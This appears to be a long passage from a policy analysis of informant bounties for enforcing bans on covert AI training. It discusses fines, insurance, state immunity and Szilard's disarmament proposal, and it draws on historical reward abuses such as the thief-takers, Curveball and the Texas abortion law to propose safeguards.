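Insurance also adds little where the violator is rich. Trout notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay any fine that an insurer could cover. Insurance would matter most for start-ups, small resellers and individual employees. They also have the least reason to buy it voluntarily, because a fine can't take more than they own. Economists call such parties "judgment-proof", and Trout says that only compulsory insurance will reach them.

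Quinn hasn't decided whether insurance should be compulsory. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* considers it excessive for the whole population, discusses requiring it of all software engineers, and finds no decisive argument either way. If insurance were voluntary, the bounty would again not be guaranteed, because a covert project would not insure itself.

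Quinn would imprison people who still cannot pay. He suggests that they might work off the debt remotely from their cells, though this would give people convicted of illegal AI research access to computers. Prison would have to provide much of the deterrence anyway, because two days of daily fines would ruin an engineer with savings of $2 million, and a third day's fine would then be no threat. Economists have long recommended fining offenders as much as they can pay before resorting to imprisonment.

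The informant might still do well if many people were involved. If a court could seize an average of $300,000 from each of 100 people, it would have $30 million to share out. But the same average from three academics would come to $900,000, and a 20 per cent share of that would be $180,000, far less than an AI engineer earns in a year.

Another limit is the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a traveller whose only crime was failing to declare it, because the penalty was grossly disproportionate to the offence. Prosecutors could argue that illegal AI training is much more serious, but a fine of $1 million a day for a junior technician would still be hard to defend.

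### People who expect a fortune, or believe they are right

The fine needed to deter a violator depends on what the violator expects to gain. A founder who sees a 5 per cent chance of making $100 billion has an expected gain of $5 billion. At a 60 per cent chance of conviction, the fine would have to exceed $8.3 billion. No fine would deter a founder who believes that the first company to build superintelligence will control the world economy.

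Deterrence also depends on what the violator believes the chance of conviction to be. Trout describes founders of technology start-ups as famously optimistic and overconfident. If a founder put the chance at 10 per cent when it was really 60, deterring them would take the $500 million fine in the earlier table, but a legislature using the real chance would have set the fine at $83 million.

Other developers aren't motivated by money. *The Goal* concedes that some might see gambling with humanity's future as "the morally imperative option". A fine wouldn't change their minds, but it might still make it harder for them to continue.

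Quinn's best reply is that the scheme can stop a large project without deterring its founder, because the project also needs engineers, electricians, suppliers and investors. Most of them have no ambition to control the world and would rather keep their savings than join. The founder could offer to pay their fines, but no court would enforce such a promise, and the daily fines for 100 people would soon exhaust most private fortunes.

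This argument is convincing for projects that need many ordinary employees, but weaker for small teams of believers. The threat of fines would tend to leave only such teams, and they may be able to do much more if AI systems take over most of the research.

### Why a state's project needs another source of money

Guaranteed payment by an insurer would not stop states from escaping fines through sovereign immunity, the rule that generally protects one state from the courts of another. Extinction Bounties claims it would, but an insurer pays only on a policy that somebody has bought, and only after a judgment that binds the policyholder. A government with a secret programme would not buy foreign insurance or accept a foreign court's verdict. It could order a domestic insurer to pay, but then it would be fining itself.

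Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* suggests that a single powerful country could get round this by fining foreign researchers who do business with its citizens, much as the United States applies its sanctions and anti-corruption laws abroad. Quinn thinks the rule would be very unlikely to cause armed conflict because it would affect only a few thousand people.

He may be right about war, but governments have other ways to retaliate. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of American prosecutors in a case about sanctions on Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, and it held them for nearly three years. Also, a researcher who stayed in China would never pay the fine, so there would be no money for the informant.

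Public money can fill that gap. American law already offers up to $500,000 for original information about illegal nuclear weapons or material, and nobody has to collect a fine first (U.S. Code's *50 USC 47a*). A related provision lets officials admit a foreign informant and their immediate family as immigrants. But the reward covers only weapons and material that someone illegally makes or acquires in the United States, or illegally moves into or out of the country, so it would not pay someone who exposed another country's programme within its own borders.

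In *On Disarmament*, a paper for a meeting of the Pugwash scientists' movement, the physicist Leo Szilard (1961) doubted that any number of foreign inspectors could find bombs the Soviet government wanted to hide. He proposed a more ambitious plan, in which each government would ask its own citizens to report violations. In the United States, the president would announce on television that any secret weapons must be the work of over-zealous officials, and that exposing them was a patriotic duty. The informant would receive $1 million tax-free, about $11 million in today's money, and could take it abroad to live in luxury with their family.

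Szilard's offer answers the objection that led Scher and colleagues to leave payments out of their draft treaty, since an informant rewarded by their own president is hardly betraying the country. But it fails in the worst case, where the president ordered the secret project and would not make the offer sincerely. Szilard doubted that the same speech would work in the Soviet Union, where people would find it hard to believe that any agency had acted against the government's orders. In October 1960, he had raised the general idea of relying on Soviet citizens in a discussion with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and came away thinking that Moscow would seriously consider it.

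The choice of who funds the reward therefore depends on the violator:

| | The violator's fine | One government's budget | A treaty fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The violator or its insurer | That country's taxpayers | All the members |
| Best target | Companies and individuals within a court's reach | Foreign states, and violators with no money | Member states |
| Who approves payment | A court | That government's officials | The treaty's council |
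| Main weakness | Nothing to collect from a state | Informants may look like traitors | An accused member might block the payment |

No treaty fund of this kind exists, but one need not be expensive. A $50 million reward would be about 13% of the $380 million cost of a hidden 10 MW data centre. Under the draft treaty's voting rules, China or the United States could veto a payment to someone who had informed on it, so the fund would need a separate panel to approve awards. Asylum would matter as much as the money, and the informant's family would have to leave the country before the accused government learned who the informant was.

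Szilard worried that people would stop looking if there was nothing to find, so he proposed that the government appoint small committees to hide real bombs. The committees would receive a bonus for as long as the bombs stayed hidden, and citizens would earn a substantial reward for finding one. Other countries could record how long the bombs stayed hidden to estimate how quickly a real violation would come to light, a number missing from every calculation here.

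An enforcer could do the same with AI chips. If it had 20 teams each hide a small cluster and the public exposed 12 within a year, the estimated chance of detection would be about 60 per cent. With only 20 teams, the plausible range would be roughly 40 to 80 per cent, so the fine needed to cancel a $50 million gain would be between $63 million and $125 million. The chance of detecting a real project would probably be lower, because a government hiding one would choose its people more carefully than the trial teams would.

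## Could bounties produce false or corrupted evidence?

The reward calculations so far assume that informants promptly report real violations, with evidence they obtained honestly. But a reward of several million dollars also gives people a reason to invent a violation, arrange one, take money to keep quiet about one, or let one continue. England paid large public rewards for catching criminals for more than a century, and all of these abuses occurred there.

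### False accusation and the thief-takers

From 1692, Parliament offered £40 to whoever caught and successfully prosecuted a highway robber. Between 1720 and 1752, royal proclamations usually added £100 for robberies in or near London. Clayton and Shoemaker (2022), in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*, compare the £140 total with the roughly £40 a year that an artisan's family lived on, although about seven people typically shared each reward. Some men, known as thief-takers, made a business of catching and prosecuting robbers for these rewards.

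In 1754, Stephen McDaniel's gang set up a robbery and had the robbers convicted. The gang's agent, Thomas Blee, led two young men called Kelly and Ellis to rob James Salmon, who was secretly a member of the gang. Other members arrested the pair, and a jury at Maidstone convicted them. Joseph Cox, a constable in Kent, relates in *A faithful narrative of the most wicked and inhuman transactions* that he had already caught Blee and hidden him from his friends. Blee's confession exposed the plot. *The lives of Stephen M'daniel, John Berry, James Egan* (1755) describes the earlier case of a porter named Kidden, who was hanged on the gang's evidence. A later pamphlet, *Hone's interesting history of the memorable blood conspiracy*, accuses the gang of taking seventy lives by false testimony for £1,720, but that figure comes from the pamphlet's title page and needs better support.

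A court sentenced the gang to the pillory and prison for conspiracy, and a crowd killed one of them. A jury also found two of the men guilty of murdering Kidden, but the judges doubted whether causing a death by perjury counted as murder, and neither man was hanged for it.

Clayton and Shoemaker think historians have made too much of such scandals. Over 90 per cent of the people in their sample from 1728 to 1733 collected rewards at only one session of the court, and apart from a few notorious cases they found little evidence of widespread corruption. The rewards also increased prosecutions, with London courts trying over two-thirds more alleged highway robbers when the £100 was on offer.

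Exaggeration was probably more common than invention. The reward depended on a conviction for the full offence, so a witness had reason to describe a theft as a violent robbery. From 1720 to 1751, juries at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, convicted 53 per cent of accused highway robbers on the full charge, against 33 per cent of defendants generally. Stronger evidence may explain some of that gap. But one of the court's clerks told Parliament in 1816 that rewards probably "warp the minds of witnesses", and Parliament abolished the rewards two years later.

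A technician who saw busy chips might likewise come to remember a training run if bounties were paid only for reports of training. In the earlier example, a technician's story was 50 times more likely if the site was a covert AI project, and it raised the chance that it was one from 2.2 to 53 per cent. If a bounty doubled the number of true stories and multiplied false ones by five, the factor of 50 would drop to 20, and the same story would raise the chance to only 31 per cent.

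Two remedies need few resources. Under the Senate-passed version of the chip-smuggling bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, officials would pay only for information given under penalty of perjury and could ban people who repeatedly send in reports that aren't credible. A record of an informant's past accusations also helps. John Waller prosecuted a string of innocent men between 1730 and 1732, but jurors came to distrust him, and judges reprieved all but one of the few men they had sentenced to death on his word.

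### Curveball's reward was a visa

The case of Curveball, an Iraqi defector, shows that informants could still give false evidence without cash bounties. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) reports that he landed in Munich in November 1999 and told immigration officials he had embezzled government money. In a refugee centre, he changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew germs. German intelligence gave him a flat and a stipend. After he received asylum in 2001, he largely stopped cooperating.

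CIA officials concluded that he had wanted a German visa. In 2011 he said he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein, as RFE/RL reported. Either motive could lead someone to report a secret AI laboratory that doesn't exist. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers asylum and no money, so it would reward an informant who lied to get a visa.

Curveball's story could be checked against satellite photographs. He described trucks driving in and out of a warehouse near Baghdad, but photographs from 1997 showed a wall blocking their route. The Americans told their German colleagues that other sources had confirmed his account, but all three of those sources were frauds. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), from an official inquiry, found that virtually all the intelligence on mobile germ factories came from Curveball, and that analysts gave it too much weight because it fitted what they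 already believed. It also describes how daily reports from one source can feel like confirmation.

The claims were in doubt before the American secretary of state presented them to the United Nations in February 2003. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) traces the doubts through the CIA, where the analysts who had to judge the source had already used his story in a major report and had a stake in it being true. The agency's two most senior officials deny that anyone warned them.

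An enforcer should therefore question informants directly and assign people who did not recruit them to check their claims. Confirmation should come from someone who gets no share of the reward. If an informant turns out to have lied, the enforcer has to withdraw every report based on that informant. American agencies had no uniform rule for doing this. Asylum complicates checking because genuine defectors need protection before anyone can confirm their claims. Temporary protection that becomes permanent after confirmation would discourage some liars, but also honest engineers who fear that investigators might fail to confirm their claims and send them and their families home.

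### Staged violations

Grunewald considers whether rewards would tempt people to break export rules on purpose, and argues that they would lose money by doing so. If two partners staged an illegal shipment and one of them reported it, the penalty would be $10 million and the award between $1 million and $3 million, so together they would lose at least $7 million.

That holds only if the partners pay the penalty themselves. A sales manager could slip a banned shipment past an employer's checks and have a friend report it. The employer would owe $10 million, and the two would share up to $3 million. Grunewald acknowledges this exception but calls it extremely unlikely, because there are no known cases in other successful programmes, and adds that an attempt would at least expose weak compliance procedures. This is only moderately reassuring, because a successful fraud would look like an ordinary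 case, and the McDaniel gang used essentially the same method, with Kelly and Ellis bearing the penalty.

Insurance creates another way to do it, just as fire insurance gives some owners a reason to burn down their own buildings. The partners could set up a small reseller with no assets. Under the chip bill they would gain nothing, because the award is a share of the money collected and the reseller would have none. Under a fine-insured bounty, the insurer would pay the $10 million, the informant would collect a share, and the insurer could recover nothing from the reseller.

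Schemes that give the informant the whole fine are the easiest to cheat. Suppose everyone convicted owes $1 million. One conspirator could recruit outsiders into a banned project, and a partner who stayed out of it could then report them all and collect the fines.

| Outsiders convicted with the bait | Conspirators' net gain, whole fine | Conspirators' net gain, 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | −$0.8 million |
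| 1 | $1 million | −$0.6 million |
| 4 | $4 million | Nothing |
| 9 | $9 million | $1 million |

If the bounty is the whole fine, an informant could profit by tempting just one gullible outsider into breaking the law. The outsider would have trouble pleading entrapment, because in American law that defense generally applies only when the government or its agents induced the crime.

The obvious remedy is to pay nothing to anyone who planned the violation. The False Claims Act lets a judge reduce such a person's share, but the chip bill's list of disqualifications doesn't mention planners. The rule should exclude only planners, because engineers who followed orders on a covert project are the best witnesses an enforcer is likely to get, and a ban on rewards for all participants would lose most of them.

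### Selling silence

Jonathan Wild, who called himself "thief-taker general", had as many as 150 thieves prosecuted between 1714 and 1724. He also ran an office that returned stolen goods to their owners for a fee. The reward for turning in thieves gave him power over those he had not yet turned in, because he could do it at any time. The authorities executed him in 1725.

A bounty hunter could do the same to an AI company. In an example from Extinction Bounties, a laboratory faces a $50 million fine for secret training, and the hunter who caught it would earn $10 million for reporting it. The laboratory offers $15 million for silence. If the hunter accepts, the hunter is $5 million better off and the laboratory saves $35 million. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million would leave both better off.

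Hanson argues in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* that deals to buy a hunter's silence are harder to make than they look. The violator can't be sure that another hunter won't find the same evidence, or buy it from this one. The hunter may lack proof and be recording the conversation to get it. The hunter can also come back for more money, so a careful violator would pay in instalments. Hanson expects hunters to get much less than the full fine for their silence.

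That may be tolerable for ordinary crime, since the offender still pays something. But under a training ban, the enforcer would lose its witness and the training would continue.

Hanson proposes two remedies, each with a drawback. The first is to forbid these deals, along with most contact between hunters and insurers, when the fine is more than about three times the bounty. This would also stop hunters from warning an insurer that a client was about to commit a crime. He would probably exempt amateurs, because they come across evidence with little effort and in small numbers. That exemption makes little sense for AI, where the amateur is an engineer with access to the job logs.

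His other remedy, in *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers*, is to keep the bounty close to the fine. A bounty of $45 million shrinks the room for a deal from $40 million to $5 million, but it also brings back the problem of staged violations. A low share is safer when the team is big, because the violator has to buy off everyone who knows. If each person wanted at least $10 million, silencing five would cost as much as the fine.

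Taking money to keep quiet about a federal offence is already a crime in the United States, but the maximum sentence is one year in prison, which is a weak deterrent when $15 million is at stake. A longer sentence would help. So would promising leniency and a full reward to anyone who took the money and then reported the violation, because whoever paid for silence could never trust the person they paid to keep it.

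### Waiting for the reward to grow

Hanson worries that a bounty hunter who sees a crime coming may let it happen and then claim the bounty. James Hardy Vaux, a transported thief who compiled a dictionary of criminal slang in 1812, similarly explained that English officers would leave a petty thief alone until he "weighed forty", meaning that he had committed a crime serious enough to earn them £40.

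Quinn's proposal to fine everyone again for each day of illegal work would make it very profitable for informants to delay reporting. In a team of 100 with fines of $1 million a day each, an informant with a 20 per cent share would earn $20 million by reporting after one day and $600 million after a month, assuming the fines could be paid. The main reason to hurry is that a colleague may report first. If there is a 5 per cent chance of that each day, the informant's expected reward is highest after about 20 days. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes three days, so it could finish long before the informant reports.

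The legislature could let fines keep growing but calculate the reward as if the violation had stopped soon after the informant learned of it. It could also reward tips about violations that haven't happened yet. The chip bill covers attempts and conspiracies and invites reports of goods that are about to leave the country. It also makes timeliness one of four factors in setting the award.

Deadlines should be generous, though. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least two-thirds of whistleblowers spoke up within a year, so a strict one-year limit could have excluded up to a third. People also hesitate because they are frightened or unsure, and an official can't easily distinguish those reasons for delay from greed.

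### Hacked and stolen evidence

In his early, partly joking essay, Quinn wrote that someone who used a virus to record GPU activity on a large scale could sell valuable information to insurers and bounty hunters. Such a virus would work fairly well on small clusters, which satellites can't find. Using it would also be a serious crime, and nearly all the infected computers would belong to gamers, film studios and others who aren't covertly developing AI.

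American prosecutors might still be able to use the results. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) the Supreme Court let prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had stolen. *United States v. Jarrett* (2003) is closer to Quinn's virus. An anonymous hacker had infected a man's computer, found images of child abuse and sent them to the police. A federal appeals court allowed the evidence because the FBI had not done enough to make the hacker its agent.

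A bounty could change that result. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee who had been a paid informant opened a suspicious piece of luggage in the hope of another reward from the Drug Enforcement Administration. The appeals court treated him as an agent of the government and threw out the evidence. If a law advertised millions of dollars for proof of illegal training and officials routinely paid hackers, defence lawyers would cite *Walther* to get hacked evidence excluded. Refusing to pay for hacked material therefore protects the prosecution as well as privacy.

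The owner of stolen trade secrets could sue an insurer that knowingly bought them. American federal law generally keeps illegally intercepted phone calls out of court, even if a private person intercepted them, but that rule doesn't cover stolen emails. An international inspectorate could treat a hacked file as a lead, but it would have to consider whether a rival state had forged or planted it.

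Congress could close the loophole in the chip bill that might let someone with stolen files claim a reward after 120 days. Some true reports would then go unpaid, including those from employees who panicked and copied files they had no right to take. Those employees could still earn a reward by saying where the originals are.

### Distrust, harassment and the Texas abortion law

A bounty works by making members of a team afraid of one another. That fear is intended in covert projects, but it would also affect people on lawful ones. A researcher who noticed that a run had accidentally gone over the limit might delete the log instead of telling a colleague who could earn millions by reporting it. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty. An AI regulator could partly address the problem by offering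 the same protection for accidental breaches, though some deliberate violators would claim that theirs were accidental.

Extinction Bounties recognises that huge fines and vague offences could frighten researchers away from useful work, including work on AI safety. It treats false accusations as a smaller problem because bounty hunters earn nothing without a conviction. But that rule deters false accusations less than it seems to. If bringing a case costs $50,000 and the bounty is $10 million, a hunter profits on average from any case with more than a 1 in 200 chance of success. Up to 199 of every 200 defendants could be innocent, and all of them would need lawyers. A competitor might also sue without expecting to win.

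A Texas law that took effect in September 2021 banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy and left enforcement entirely to private lawsuits. Almost anyone could sue a person who performed or assisted an illegal abortion, for at least $10,000 plus legal costs. Defendants who won could not recover their own costs, and plaintiffs who lived in Texas could sue in their home county. Hanson lists a similar complaint from the history of English informers, who were accused of filing in distant courts that were expensive for defendants to reach.

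Opponents said the law turned neighbours into bounty hunters and was built to escape judicial review. Abortion was still a constitutional right, and clinics would normally have asked a judge to stop officials from enforcing a ban, but no official enforced this one. Supporters answered that many laws rely on private suits and that a state may choose how to enforce its rules. Late on the day the law took effect, the Supreme Court voted five to four not to block it. Abortions in Texas fell by about half within a month, even though hardly anyone had sued. Many women travelled to other states for abortions.

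The law's supporters saw that drop as a success, but it also shows that the threat of private lawsuits can stop an activity before a court has decided whether the state may forbid it. This matters for AI bounties because publishing a training method is probably protected speech, as Mark and Scher argue, and a similar law could suppress it without a trial. The SEC's system and the False Claims Act are safer than the Texas law because officials can stop a bad case.

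Texas has since reduced the profit motive. A 2025 law lets people sue suppliers of abortion pills for at least $100,000, but a claimant with no family connection to the pregnancy keeps only a tenth of the award, and the rest goes to charity.

### A bounty with the safeguards built in

The remedies fit together reasonably well, but nearly all of them would put off some honest informants.

| Rule | Abuse it limits | Honest tips it would lose |
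|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | Invention and exaggeration | People afraid to sign anything |
| Full payment only after independent confirmation | Invention | Sole witnesses, especially in small teams |
| Prison for deliberate fabrication | Invention and staging | People unsure of what they saw |
| Small early payment | Delay and blackmail | Few, but weak tips would take up investigators' time |
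| Sealed, dated report | Harassment and blackmail | People who would rather go to the press |
| No reward for illegally taken material | Hacking and theft | Outsiders with no lawful access, and insiders who copied files |

An engineer reporting a covert project would sign a sworn statement and leave it with a lawyer, who would send the enforcer a copy with the name removed. The SEC already accepts anonymous tips through lawyers. The enforcer would record the date, so that a later informant could not claim to have been first, and keep the report sealed, so that an innocent company suffered no publicity. Investigators would then check one detail that an outsider could hardly guess, such as the location of an undeclared backup. If the detail was right, the engineer would get perhaps $20,000 within a month, which is enough to pay the lawyer but too little to make lying worth the risk of prison.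 The main award would be paid only after a source with no share in it confirmed the report, and the engineer would not get more for having delayed.

The penalties should apply only to deliberate lies, since an engineer who mistakes a lawful run for a banned one has done nothing wrong. The payment rules wouldn't stop the enforcer from investigating a tip from someone who had refused to sign or had stolen a file.

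Nobody has measured how many informants such safeguards would deter. If each one except the early payment deterred 5 per cent of honest informants, the five together would deter about 23 per cent. In the earlier example of a team of 100, a reward that doubled each person's chance of reporting from 1 to 2 per cent raised the chance of at least one report from 63 to 87 per cent. With the safeguards, that chance would be about 79 per cent.
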